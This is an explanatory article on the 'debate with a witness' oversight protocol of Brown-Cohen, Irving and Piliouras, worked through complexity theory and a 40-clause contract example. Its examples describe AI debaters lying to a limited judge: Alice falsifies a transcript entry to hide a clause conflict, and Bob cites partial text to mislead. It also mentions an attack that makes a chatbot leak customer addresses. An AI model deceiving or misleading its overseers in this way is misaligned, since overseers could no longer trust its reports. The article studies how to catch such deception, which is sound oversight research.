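# Debate with a witness: how a certificate changes what a limited judge can verify

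## What are a witness, a judge and a debate?

Debate with a witness is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check in full. One AI system proposes a solution, called the *witness*, along with a step-by-step check of that solution. A second system points to one step that it claims is wrong, and a judge with little time examines that step and names the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed the method at Google DeepMind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They used computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Most of the vocabulary is older than debate and starts from the observation that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

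### Finding and checking

The number 8,051 is the product of two smaller numbers, 83 and 97. Someone who doesn't know this can search for a factor by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and will fail twenty-two times before reaching 83. Someone who is told to try 83 needs only one division to check it. The number 8,053 is prime, so no smaller number that anyone suggests, other than 1, will divide it exactly.

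A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question asked of many possible inputs. Complexity theorists identify it with the set L of all inputs whose answer is yes, and they call this set a language. If L is the set of composite numbers, then 8,051 ∈ L and 8,053 ∉ L. They measure the size of an input x by its length n, the number of digits needed to write it down. The simplest form of trial division takes a number of steps proportional to the number itself, so each extra binary digit doubles the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a binary numeral of 60 digits can stand for more than the age of the universe in seconds, and that there are numbers of around 400 decimal digits that nobody is likely to factor with all the equipment and algorithms now available. Checking a proposed factor of such a number, however, takes only one long division.

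An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, the length of its input. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, writes the limit as n^k + k for a fixed k. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. These problems are commonly treated as the feasible ones, but this is only roughly accurate. Cook points out that nobody could run a program that needs n^100 steps, even on an input of length 10.

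NP is the class of problems whose yes answers can be checked efficiently with the help of a witness. Formally, a problem L is in NP if there is a polynomial-time *checker* M such that x ∈ L exactly when some string w, of length polynomial in the length of x, makes M accept the pair, written M(x, w) = 1. The string w is called the witness, or certificate. For composite numbers, the witness is a number b, and the checker tests whether b lies strictly between 1 and x and divides x. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore w and solve the problem directly. Whether NP contains any other problems is the P versus NP question. It remains open, although Cook reports that most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ.

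The question "is 8,051 composite?" is actually in P, because mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime since 2004. Finding a factor, however, seems to be hard. Cook gives a yes-or-no version of this task: given a and b, does b have a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a? For b = 8,051, the answer is yes when a is 90 and no when a is 83. Someone who could answer such questions quickly could find the smallest factor by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about log₂ b questions, or 13 for 8,051. Many other search problems can be reduced to yes-or-no questions in a similar way, so the theory loses little by covering only yes-or-no questions.

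The definition of NP is asymmetric because every true claim has a witness and false claims have none. If a checker rejects a particular w, the claim may still be true. For example, 7 does not divide 8,051, but 8,051 is composite.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Arithmetic is enough to check a factorization, but nobody has code that decides whether a clause in a contract means what the parties intended. The people who supervise AI systems care about many questions of that second kind. To include them in the theory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an *oracle*, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The oracle stands for human judgement and other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. Formally, it is a function O from strings of l bits to {0, 1}. A machine M with access to the oracle, written M^O, can write down a question z of length l and receive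 O(z) in the next step.

Their running example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She could write a plan to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measure final-exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. The oracle answers whether a study has a "clear" flaw. An overview post on the same work, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, uses the example to distinguish two kinds of task.

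If the researcher supplies the plan and wants only the outcome, the task belongs to P^O, the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve by querying O. She might instead ask only whether caffeine helps, and leave the AI system to devise a plan and justify it. That task belongs to NP^O, which is defined like NP except that the polynomial-time checker M may query the oracle. The answer for x is yes exactly when M^O(x, w) = 1 for at least one w of polynomial length. Here the witness w is the plan with its justification. The checker goes through the justification step by step and then carries out the plan. It may query the oracle at nearly every step, which is why checking by hand would take so much work.

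In this model, a claim is "true" when there is a solution that the checker would accept if O answered all its questions. Where people misjudge, their misjudgement counts as correct in the model.

People also disagree with one another. In the version for the ICML machine-learning conference, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) picture the oracle as drawing a person at random and asking for that person's opinion, so that O(z) is 1 with some probability and each new query is an independent draw. The checker may use randomness of its own as well. Acceptance then becomes a matter of probability, and the class NP^O gives way to MA^O, named after Merlin, who supplies proofs, and Arthur, who checks them with the help of coin tosses. A problem L is in MA^O if some polynomial-time oracle machine M, which may toss coins, and some polynomial p meet two conditions:

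- if x ∈ L, **some** witness w of length p(n) makes M accept with probability above 2/3;
- if x ∉ L, **every** string w of length p(n) makes M accept with probability below 1/3.

The word "every" is essential because an untrusted party chooses w. Suppose a checker asks one random person whether a report is convincing, and most reports in favour of a false claim convince hardly anybody. An untrusted system can search for the rare report that convinces 70 per cent of people, and the checker will then accept the false claim 70 per cent of the time. This checker does not meet the definition, even if it rejects the average bad report almost every time. A checker also fails the definition if, for even one input, the best witness has, say, a one-half chance of being accepted.

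The particular thresholds matter less, because running M several times independently and taking the majority answer widens the gap between them. With three runs, an acceptance probability of 2/3 rises to 20/27 (about 0.74) and one of 1/3 falls to 7/27 (about 0.26). Further runs widen the gap more.

### Two debaters and a judge

The idea of adding an opponent comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. They proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game in which two of them state answers to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They treat whether that is true in a given setting as an empirical question.

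To find the theoretical limits of such a game, they replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. H alone can solve the problems in P. If one system gives H an answer with a proof to check, together they can solve the problems in NP. If a second system can reply to the first, and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

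Counting primes shows how an exchange of statements can replace a very long computation. Alice states how many primes there are up to 8,192 and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. She splits that half in the same way, and after thirteen halvings they disagree about a single number. H adds and subtracts along the way, then tests one number for primality. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

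The unlimited debaters are a serious weakness in the analogy. A game could favour honesty in theory even if the honest side could win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system could do. The 2018 model also does not count human judgements separately, since H is an algorithm that stands for the whole human. Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed both features of the model.

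In the formal model, a *debate* is a triple (A, B, V) of oracle machines with a common input x and a common oracle O. Alice (A) argues that x ∈ L and Bob (B) argues that it is not. In each of k rounds, both send a message, which may depend on x and on all messages from earlier rounds. The judge V, which the papers call the verifier, then outputs 1 if Alice has won and 0 if Bob has. In an application, Alice and Bob would be language models, and V would be the rules for deciding the debate. People answer the questions V asks O, whereas a debater consulting O predicts what people would say, so only V's questions count as human labour. The model does not require debaters to report their predictions truthfully.

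A *(P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol* lays down an honest strategy for each debater, which runs in time P_time, and a judge who runs in time V_time and asks the oracle q questions. It decides L with completeness c and soundness s, where 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0, under two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if x ∈ L and Alice follows her honest strategy, V outputs 1 with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
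- *Soundness*: if x ∉ L and Bob follows his honest strategy, V outputs 1 with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

When c = 1 and s = 0, the honest side always wins. "Whatever Bob does" and the matching phrase about Alice include strategies that take unlimited computing time; the limit P_time applies only to the honest side. These conditions turn the 2018 claim about lies and refutations into something one can prove or disprove for a given protocol. Unlike an NP checker, which rejects false claims by itself, the judge in a debate needs Bob's help to do so. If x ∉ L and Bob is careless or colludes with Alice, the soundness guarantee no longer holds.

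*Doubly-efficient* debate adds limits on both kinds of work. P_time must be polynomial in n. V_time must grow at most linearly in n and in the length l of an oracle question, and q must grow more slowly than n and ideally stay constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the term from earlier research on delegated computation, in which a weak computer checks the work of a strong but untrusted one. When the debate concerns a witness w, the honest debaters' time limit excludes the time needed to find w.

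### Transcripts and cross-examination

A judge with so little time cannot run the checker, so Alice runs it and records the run in a *transcript*. For a run of T steps, the transcript is a string of T bits. Bit t is the bit the machine wrote at step t, and the last bit is the verdict.

Long division is a simple example. To divide 8,053 by 61, one subtracts 61 from 80 to get 19, then 183 from 195 to get 12, then 122 from 123 to get 1. If Alice wants to pass 61 off as a factor, her record has to end with a remainder of 0, so at least one line must be false, perhaps "123 − 122 = 0". A person who looks at that line alone can see the mistake. In the formal version, each bit of the transcript has its *relevant coordinates*, the earlier bits that the machine reads to compute it. An ordinary step has only a fixed number of these, but a step that consults the oracle may have as many as l, because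 the answer depends on the whole question.

Reading all T bits would still take the judge too long. *Cross-examination*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in 2020, lets the judge read only chosen parts of the transcript. It also lets the judge and both debaters question separate copies of either debater, which cannot communicate with one another. A copy that has not seen the earlier exchange cannot adjust its answer to match, so a debater who lies has to keep the lie consistent across copies. This is easy to arrange with language models, since one can run the same model twice or delete the earlier messages from its context before asking. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for an arrangement in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to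 a single error in it. A debate about a witness takes exactly this form when human judgement is deterministic.

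## How does a debate check a witness step by step?

Suppose for now that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. (Noisy judgement needs a longer protocol.) The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues then settles a dispute over a witness in four moves. Alice, Bob and the judge all have the code of the checker M.

1. Alice writes down a string w, which she claims is a valid witness for x.
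2. Alice runs M on the pair (x, w) and writes down the transcript, a string of bits a_1, a_2, …, a_T. Whenever M has a question for the oracle, she predicts the answer and carries on.
3. Bob names one step t that he claims is wrong. He also lists the earlier entries it depends on.
4. The judge reads those entries and works out what M should write at step t, asking the oracle if t is a step that consults it. If the result matches a_t, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

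The judge asks the oracle at most one question, because M asks at most one per step. Only the first move is specific to witnesses. The other three form a protocol for checking any computation, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues run on (x, w) instead of x.

### A contract with 40 clauses

Legal drafting is one of the tasks Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind. A misplaced comma in a law or contract can cost millions, but it would be far too expensive to have experts read all of a long document to grade one attempt by a language model.

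Suppose the input x is a client's brief with 40 numbered requirements. Alice claims that there is a 40-clause contract that meets them all without contradicting itself, and her witness w is such a contract. The checker M needs 40 human judgements on whether each clause is an acceptable answer to the requirement with the same number, and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 more on whether each pair of clauses is consistent. M accepts only if all 820 answers are yes.

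The transcript has 1,639 entries, not counting the steps that copy text into questions. Entries 1 to 40 hold the answers about single clauses. Entries 41 to 820 hold the answers about pairs, in the order (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on up to (39, 40). The remaining 819 entries combine these answers one at a time. Entry 821 is 1 if entries 1 and 2 are both 1, entry 822 is 1 if entries 821 and 3 are both 1, and so on. Entry 1,639 combines the last of the 820 answers with the result so far and gives the verdict.

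In an honest run, the client's requirements are compatible and Alice drafts a good contract. She correctly predicts that people would answer yes to every question, so her transcript is a row of 1,639 ones. Bob runs M himself and finds no mistake. The rules still require him to name an entry, but any entry he picks will pass. If he picks one of the first 820, a person reads a clause or two and confirms Alice's answer. If he picks a tally entry, the judge only has to look at a few bits.

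Now suppose that two requirements conflict. Requirement 12 caps all of the supplier's liability at £1 million, and requirement 31 makes liability for late delivery unlimited. No contract can pass, because any two clauses that meet these requirements contradict each other. Alice drafts one anyway, with 40 acceptable clauses and 779 consistent pairs. The pair (12, 31) is entry 433, and its correct value is 0. That 0 enters the tally at entry 1,252, so the correct transcript has zeros from there to the end.

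Alice can hide the problem by writing a 1 at entry 433 and letting everything else follow from it. Her transcript is then all ones again. It differs from the correct one at entry 433 and the last 388 entries of the tally, 389 places in all, but only entry 433 is a wrong *step*. Entry 1,252 should be 0, but it follows correctly from the two ones Alice wrote before it. If Bob challenged that entry or the verdict, the judge would find that 1 and 1 give 1, and Alice would win. So Bob has to name entry 433. The judge then reads clauses 12 and 31 and asks a person whether they are consistent. The person answers no where Alice wrote yes, and Bob wins.

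She could instead admit the conflict at entry 433 and cheat in the tally by writing a 1 at entry 1,252. Bob would name that entry, and the judge would see that 1 and 0 do not give 1. This dispute requires no human judgement.

If Alice instead hands over the correct transcript, which ends in 0, every entry is right, so any entry Bob names will pass. Under the four moves as published, Alice then wins with a transcript in which M rejects her contract. To prevent this, the judge must also read the last entry and reject unless it is 1. The 2023 protocol omits this rule, although its proof depends on it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues include an equivalent rule that lets Bob point to the final entry if its value contradicts Alice's claim.

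Bob may also be the one lying. In the earlier example of the compatible brief and the good contract, suppose that clause 5 forbids the supplier to subcontract. Clause 22 lets the supplier hire carriers for deliveries, and its second sentence exempts them from clause 5. Bob claims that the two clauses contradict each other and names entry 207, which holds the answer for this pair. The judge reads both clauses and asks a person, who finds them consistent, so Alice wins. Bob gets only one accusation, so he can't wear the judge down with a long list.

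Bob has a better trick, because move 3 also lets him tell the judge what the disputed entry depends on. Suppose he lists clause 5 and only the first sentence of clause 22. A person who reads just that text will see a contradiction and answer no, and Alice will lose even though she is honest. So the judge has to know, without Bob's help, which text and which entries each step depends on.

This is easy if M is a *circuit*, a network of gates that each compute one bit from inputs that the wiring diagram specifies in advance. The transcript then lists the value of every gate. The judge looks up the inputs of gate t in the diagram and ignores whatever Bob says about them. For the contract, it is enough to give every clause a slot of the same length, padded with blanks, so that clause 22 always occupies the same positions. The judge can then tell from the number 207 alone that the question concerns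 the full text of clauses 5 and 22.

The 2023 paper describes M as a Turing machine, which makes the point less simple because a Turing machine reads whichever memory cell its head has reached, and the head's position can depend on everything the machine did before. Textbook constructions turn such a machine into a circuit, but this adds some steps.

The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses circuits from the start. All parties know the wiring, and every gate is an ordinary logic gate with two inputs, so no gate calls on human judgement. To check one gate in a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits for the gate's number, one bit for its value and two for its inputs, which is 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses circuits in which some gates consult the oracle, and the contract's checker is a circuit of this kind.

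With both repairs, the judge makes at most one human judgement about the contract instead of 820, and never reads more than two of its 40 clauses. For a 400-clause contract, the checker's total would rise to 80,200 judgements, but the judge would still make at most one. This reduction depends on Bob pointing to the right place. A single no among the 820 answers changes the verdict, and Chen and colleagues explain that in such cases a verifier working with only one AI system would have to check every oracle call.

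### The theorem and its proof

In a time bound, O(T) means "at most some constant times T", and O(1) means "at most some constant". This O is unrelated to the oracle.

Theorem 7.1 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers any problem L in NP^O whose checker M runs in time T and makes oracle queries of length l. Given a witness, a debate with cross-examination decides L with completeness 1 and soundness 0. The honest debaters run in time O(T), while the judge runs in time O(l log T) and makes O(1) oracle queries.

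In the proof below, M is a circuit, so the judge knows what each step depends on. The judge rejects any transcript that does not end in 1.

*Completeness.* Suppose x ∈ L. Then some w makes M accept, and the honest Alice writes it down. She runs M on (x, w) and records every step correctly. The last entry is 1 because M accepts. Bob can only name a number t between 1 and T. Whichever he names, a_t is what M computes from the entries that step t depends on, so the judge's check succeeds and Alice wins, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

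*Soundness.* Suppose x ∉ L, and let w be any string that Alice offers. By the definition of NP^O, M rejects (x, w), so the correct transcript y ends in 0. If Alice's transcript a also ends in 0, the judge rejects it at once. If it ends in 1, then a and y differ. Let t be the first step where they differ. Step t depends only on earlier entries, and a and y agree on those, so M would compute y_t from Alice's own earlier entries. Alice wrote something else, so the judge will find the error if Bob names step t. Bob can always find t by running M on (x, w) and comparing his transcript with hers from the beginning.

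The original proof states only that at least one wrong step exists and that Bob can find it by running M. The first difference shows why this is so, and it is the entry Bob should name. In the contract with the false answer at entry 433, the 388 wrong tally entries all come later, and Bob would not have won the debate by naming any of them.

Bob's task is also much easier than proving the claim he defends. Alice could have offered exponentially many strings, but he only has to consider the one she chose. His victory therefore doesn't refute her claim. If the client's requirements are compatible but Alice drafts a careless contract, she loses the debate even though her claim is true.

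*Efficiency.* Each honest debater runs M once. For a Turing machine, recording the head's position takes O(log T) bits, so simulating a step takes O(log T) time and the whole run takes O(T log T). The judge reads the last entry, the disputed entry and the entries that the disputed one depends on. If the step consults the oracle, the disputed entry may depend on up to l entries. Each has an address of O(log T) bits, so the judge needs O(l log T) time to look them up and carry out one step, which includes at most one oracle question.

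This calculation gives the debaters a running time of O(T log T), but Theorem 7.1 states a bound of O(T). Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive Theorem 7.1 from Theorem 5.3, the corresponding result for computations without a witness, and state in the proof that the running times are the same. But the debaters' time in Theorem 5.3 is O(T log T). The ICML version is inconsistent, since Theorem 7.1 still has the O(T) bound and the same proof, while the table of results lists the theorem under O(T log T). Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides also give O(T log T), and the overview post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the honest debater's overhead as at most a logarithmic factor.

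The published proof therefore supports a bound of O(T log T). The extra log T factor is about 20 for a check of a million steps. It comes entirely from keeping track of the head, so it disappears if we count each step of M as one unit of work.

### Why the judge needs cross-examination

Cross-examination lets the judge skip most of what Alice has written. In Theorem 5.1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol that doesn't use cross-examination. It resembles the debate about counting primes, except that the debaters keep halving a stretch of time instead of a range of numbers.

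A *configuration* is a complete snapshot of M at one moment, with everything in its memory, the position of its head and its internal state. Alice claims that M gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one in T steps, and she states the configuration halfway through. If her overall claim is false, at least one half of the run must be false as well. Bob says which half, Alice states the configuration in the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way. After about log₂ T rounds, they disagree about a single step. The judge checks that every configuration Alice has stated is a possible configuration of M, and then checks the disputed step with at most one oracle question. (In both versions of the paper, the printed instructions have the halves the wrong way round, and send the debate into the second half when Bob objects to the first.)

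If Alice's claim is true, she runs M once and always states the correct configuration, so the debate ends at a correct step whatever Bob chooses. If her claim is false, Bob runs M from the start of the disputed stretch to its middle. He chooses the first half if his result differs from Alice's configuration, and the second half if it agrees. The half he chooses always contains an error, so the last step must be wrong or one of the configurations must be invalid. Bob simulates T/2 steps in the first round, T/4 in the next and so on, for a total of fewer than T. Both debaters therefore stay within O(T log T), as they do with cross-examination, and the judge still asks only O(1) questions.

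The judge's reading time is much worse. If M uses S bits of memory, each configuration is about S bits long, and the judge reads about log₂ T of them, which takes O(S log T) time. In the halving protocol, the starting configuration is the input itself, so every configuration includes the brief and the whole contract. Getting from 1,639 steps down to one takes 11 halvings, so the judge would have to read the contract about eleven times to settle a dispute about clauses 12 and 31, whereas with cross-examination the judge reads only those two clauses, once.

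Keeping the contract on a separate page that M can read but not change would shorten the snapshots. The checker would then have to remember little more than its place in the list, the current question and the tally so far. But Alice wrote the contract, and a judge who reads only two clauses of it is already using the freedom that cross-examination provides. A separate page also doesn't help with a checker that builds up a large working memory of its own, such as a growing table of every term the contract defines. If S is close to T, the halving judge spends more time reading than M takes to run, although the number of human judgements stays small.

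The two protocols also differ in how much Alice writes and when. In the halving protocol, she writes about S log₂ T bits over log₂ T rounds. With cross-examination, she writes all T entries at once, and Bob replies once. This written record can be far longer, but Bob does the extra reading.

Alice must write the entire transcript before Bob chooses a step. If she could supply entries on request, she could change them to suit his challenge. She would admit that entry 433 is 0 if he challenged the pair (12, 31), but claim that it is 1 if he challenged the tally at entry 1,252. Either answer would pass its check, and the judge would never see both. When she has to write down a single value for entry 433 in advance, one of the two steps is wrong and Bob can see which.

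The deterministic protocol works without questioning separate copies of the debaters, because the written transcript already commits Alice to one set of answers. Separate copies matter when human judgement is noisy and the debaters have to toss coins together.

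## Which claims can be verified with a witness that could not be without one?

In a debate without a witness, Alice runs an agreed program on x alone and defends the transcript in the same way. Honest Alice and honest Bob must then each be able to reach the answer on their own in polynomial time. This kind of debate covers P^O, the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer with the help of human judgements.

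Better rules would not let a debate without a witness decide anything outside P^O, provided that human judgement is deterministic and that the judge and both honest strategies run in polynomial time. Suppose such a debate decides L. Then anyone could run honest Alice against honest Bob and read the verdict. The verdict is correct because one of the two is on the right side, and an honest strategy on the right side beats every opponent. This simulation is a polynomial-time program that consults O, so L is in P^O. The debate saves the judge work, but it can only settle questions that the debaters could have worked out alone.

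If Alice starts with a witness, the range of verifiable claims grows to NP^O, and the same simulation shows that it includes nothing outside NP^O. A checker can take any string w, run honest Alice from w against honest Bob, and accept if Alice wins. If x ∈ L, Alice wins when w is a valid witness, and if x ∉ L, Bob wins for every w.

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so a witness might turn out to add nothing for purely mathematical claims. With an oracle, a witness certainly helps in some cases. Suppose a proposal is a string of 40 bits, people would approve at most one of the 2^40 possible strings (about 1.1 trillion), and a rejection gives no hint about where the good one is. Without a witness, an honest debater has to try the strings one by one, which takes about 550 billion questions on average if a good proposal exists and 1.1 trillion if none does. With the good string as a witness,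 one question is enough. Human judgement is usually more helpful than the oracle in this example, since a person who rejects a contract can often say which clause is bad.

### Following a plan and proposing one

In the caffeine example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice and Bob can both carry out a plan that the researcher supplies and know the result before the debate starts. If the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps, Alice has to devise the plan and justify it.

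Bob's job hardly changes, because he still runs an agreed procedure and looks for a wrong step. Alice now has to devise a plan, and her freedom to choose which one can make the answer unreliable. Suppose trials of at least six weeks show no benefit from caffeine, but the results show a benefit when four-week trials are included, and people would accept either cutoff as clearly justified. The checker will then accept a plan that finds a benefit and another that finds none, so Alice can win by defending either answer, and Bob can't point to an error in either plan.

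The protocol worked correctly here, since the formal claim was only that *some* acceptable plan finds a benefit. A researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps needs a stricter checker, perhaps one that also tests whether the result survives other reasonable cutoffs. Conversely, if there are too few trials for any acceptable plan to find a benefit, the formal claim is false even though caffeine might help.

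### What Alice's defeat shows

When the researcher supplies the plan, a debate between competent debaters settles the question whether Alice wins or loses, and a loss means the plan's answer is no. When Alice has to supply a witness, the debate settles the question only if she wins.

Alice's honest strategy begins with writing down a valid witness. If she doesn't have one, she has no honest strategy, and the completeness guarantee doesn't apply to her. Bob can win without a witness of his own by finding a flaw in hers, so her defeat shows only that the witness she gave failed.

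When Alice loses, the strength of the evidence against her claim depends on how good she is at finding witnesses. Suppose that half of all client briefs allow a workable contract. If Alice drafts one in 90 per cent of the cases where it exists, a brief on which she loses has a 1 in 11 chance of allowing one. If she succeeds in just 10 per cent of those cases, the chance is 9 in 19, or 47 per cent, which is barely below the 50 per cent chance before the debate.

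Alice may know that a witness exists without having it. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), a report on debate research at OpenAI, describes a debate about whether any binary string satisfies a condition Q. The honest debater has an argument that such a string must exist, but neither debater knows what it is. The dishonest debater says that there is none, divides the strings into cases, and claims that none of them contains a solution. The honest debater has to say which case is wrong, and can only guess. If there is a single solution of 40 bits and each round halves the range, she must guess right 40 times in a row, and her chance is about 1 in 1.1 trillion. If she had the string, she could identify the right case in every round by reading one digit.

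Sometimes a different checker solves the problem. A primality test can show that a large number is composite without revealing any factor. If Alice has run only this test, she loses when the checker requires a factor but wins when the agreed check is to run the test. Similarly, if her argument that a solution exists can be written as a proof with checkable steps, that proof can serve as the witness. Which claims can be verified therefore depends heavily on what the people who write the checker agree to count as evidence.

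### Where witnesses come from

The theory leaves out the work of finding w, which can range from none to more than all the world's computers could do. Hash functions show both extremes. SHA-256, a standard one, turns any file into a string of 256 bits. A *preimage* of a target y is a file w whose hash is y. A computer can check a proposed preimage in a tiny fraction of a second. Someone who made y by hashing w already has a preimage, but for anyone given only y, no known method is much better than trying files at random, which would take about 2^256 attempts.

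Suppose Alice claims that y has a 64-byte preimage. If she chose the preimage w first and published its hash as y, she can win the debate immediately by showing w to the judge. If she sees only y, she has no realistic way to win, although the claim is equally true. If y is chosen by tossing coins, a 64-byte preimage almost certainly exists, because there are 2^512 such files and only 2^256 possible hashes. But no one holds one, so no debate will establish the claim.

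Membership of NP^O therefore depends only on the claims, but the outcome of a debate also depends on who is debating. A programmer who has hidden a back door in some software has a perfect witness that it exists, because she knows the input that opens it, while an auditor may search for that input for years. Skilled searchers fall between these extremes. An experienced lawyer doesn't try every possible contract to find a good one, and a language model that has learned from many contracts may also need only a few attempts.

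Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a valid witness wins, but not that training will teach Alice to find one. They propose training the debaters by self-play and rewarding them for winning. If Alice never produces a valid witness for some kind of problem, she loses every such debate against a competent Bob and has no successes to learn from. Planting can help researchers here, because a problem built around a known solution certainly has one. For debates that break a problem into parts, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly suggests having Bob make up related problems with planted solutions and requiring Alice to show that she can solve them.

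### Claims that nothing works, and claims that something is best

Many claims about safety are universal. A company might say that no message of up to 1,000 characters will make its customer-service chatbot reveal another customer's address. A single successful message refutes this, and anyone can check the message by sending it. So the witness comes from Bob, who disputes the claim. He writes down an attack and the transcript of a check that it works, and Alice looks for a wrong step in the transcript.

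Honest Alice now only has to find the flaw in an attack that fails, which is easier than honest Bob's job of finding one that succeeds. If a successful attack exists and Bob can't find it, Alice wins with a false claim. This makes a missing witness more dangerous than when Alice needed it, because the judge now accepts a false claim instead of rejecting a true one, and customers discover the error later.

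Alice can sometimes give a positive reason instead. If the chatbot has no connection to the database of addresses, that rules out every attack on the database, and a checker can confirm the missing connection by going through the system's design. The design and the argument then serve as a witness for the universal claim. The claim that 8,053 is prime is also universal, because it means that no number from 2 to 8,052 divides 8,053, but a computer can settle it in polynomial time. coNP is the class of claims that have short refutations when they are false. Most complexity theorists expect that some true claims in coNP have no short proof.

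"This is the best option" is also a universal claim, since it says that no other option is better. Bob refutes it by naming a better one. If he fails, the judge knows only that Alice's option beats everything Bob could find. For some problems, Alice can also prove that no better option exists. Suppose she says that a school needs at least five rooms for a timetable with fixed lesson times. She can point to five lessons that are all in progress at ten o'clock. If her claim is true, such a moment always exists. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that would show, in every case, that a delivery route through many towns is the shortest.

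A claim about the best possible value requires evidence from both debaters. If Alice says that the cheapest way to do a job costs exactly £12,000, she must produce an option at that price. If she is wrong, Bob must either show that her option fails or find a cheaper one. A customer who would accept anything below £13,000 should ask only for that. Alice then needs one suitable option, and Bob doesn't have to search for a cheaper one.

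### Claims with a witness on both sides

Alice can prove that 8,051 has a prime factor between 90 and 100 by offering 97. Bob can prove that it has none between 84 and 96 by offering the full factorization, 83 × 97. To verify Bob's claim, the checker multiplies the two numbers, tests that both are prime and confirms that neither lies in the range. Every number has only one factorization into primes, so 8,051 has no other prime factors.

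Claims like these belong to both NP and coNP, so whoever is right can prove it if they can find the witness. For a 400-digit number, Bob would have to factor it completely, and Alice would have to find at least the factor in the range. The debate can now end with a proof of yes, a proof of no, or no valid witness from either side. In the last case, the judge should leave the question open rather than award the win to the default side.

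If the question allows any divisor instead of only prime factors, Alice's witness is as short as before, but Bob's factorization may no longer settle the question. A number with 40 different prime factors has at least 2^40 divisors, and a list of the primes doesn't quickly show whether some product of them falls in a given range.

Letting both sides submit witnesses can also expose a bad checker. In the caffeine example with two acceptable cutoffs, one debater could submit a plan that finds a benefit and the other a plan that finds none. If both pass, the researcher learns that her standard for an acceptable plan is too loose. She would not learn this if only Alice proposed a plan.

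### Plans that must survive every objection

Some claims combine a search by Alice with a search by Bob. Suppose Alice claims to have a contract that keeps the client's loss below £1 million, whichever of 40 listed mishaps occur. If at most three can occur together, there are 10,701 combinations, including the one with no mishaps. The checker can go through them all, so the claim is in NP^O and Bob can find any failure by running the check.

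If the mishaps can occur in any combination, there are 2^40 cases, so a feasible checker can't test the contract against all of them, only against one that somebody names. Honest Alice has to find a contract that survives every combination, which is hard, but she then only has to check it against the one Bob chooses. Honest Bob could previously expose any bad contract by running M. Now he has to find a combination that ruins it, so he may lose if he can't find one.

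The exchange can continue. Perhaps each combination of mishaps calls for a response from the client, and each response invites a countermove by the supplier. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes the standard formal version, a logical formula of the form

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … φ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …),

where every variable is true or false. One player chooses the variables marked ∃ ("there is") and wants φ to come out true. The other chooses those marked ∀ ("for all") and wants it false. The whole formula is true exactly when the first player can force a win. With only ∃ at the front, this is an ordinary witness claim, and the first player writes the witness down.

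A witness for the full formula would have to be a complete strategy, with a reply to every sequence of objections. If Bob has two possible objections in each of 40 rounds, there are 2^40 sequences. Alice replies only to the objections Bob actually makes, without ever writing down the full strategy, and the judge evaluates φ at the end.

### Debaters without a time limit

Irving and colleagues used a 1981 theorem about games, which Feigenbaum credits to Chandra and colleagues, to show that debaters with unlimited computing time can settle every problem in PSPACE. Such games can't decide anything beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by trying the possible moves one after another and backtracking. The search may take exponential time, but the computer needs to remember only the current line of play.

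| Class | A typical claim | What the honest side must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| P^O | This plan gives the answer yes | Carry out the plan in polynomial time |
| NP^O | Some plan passes this check | Alice: have such a plan. Bob: check Alice's plan in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | Alice has a reply to every sequence of objections | Find a winning move at every turn, with no limit on time |
| NEXP | Some exponentially long string passes this check | Alice: supply any part of the string on request. Bob: find where a false one fails |

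A judge with tight limits can still decide problems in the larger classes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only O(log n) bits of the input and the debate. They also prove that O(log n) bits are enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows the judge some extra advice depending only on the length of the input. Their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list debaters with limited time as an open problem.

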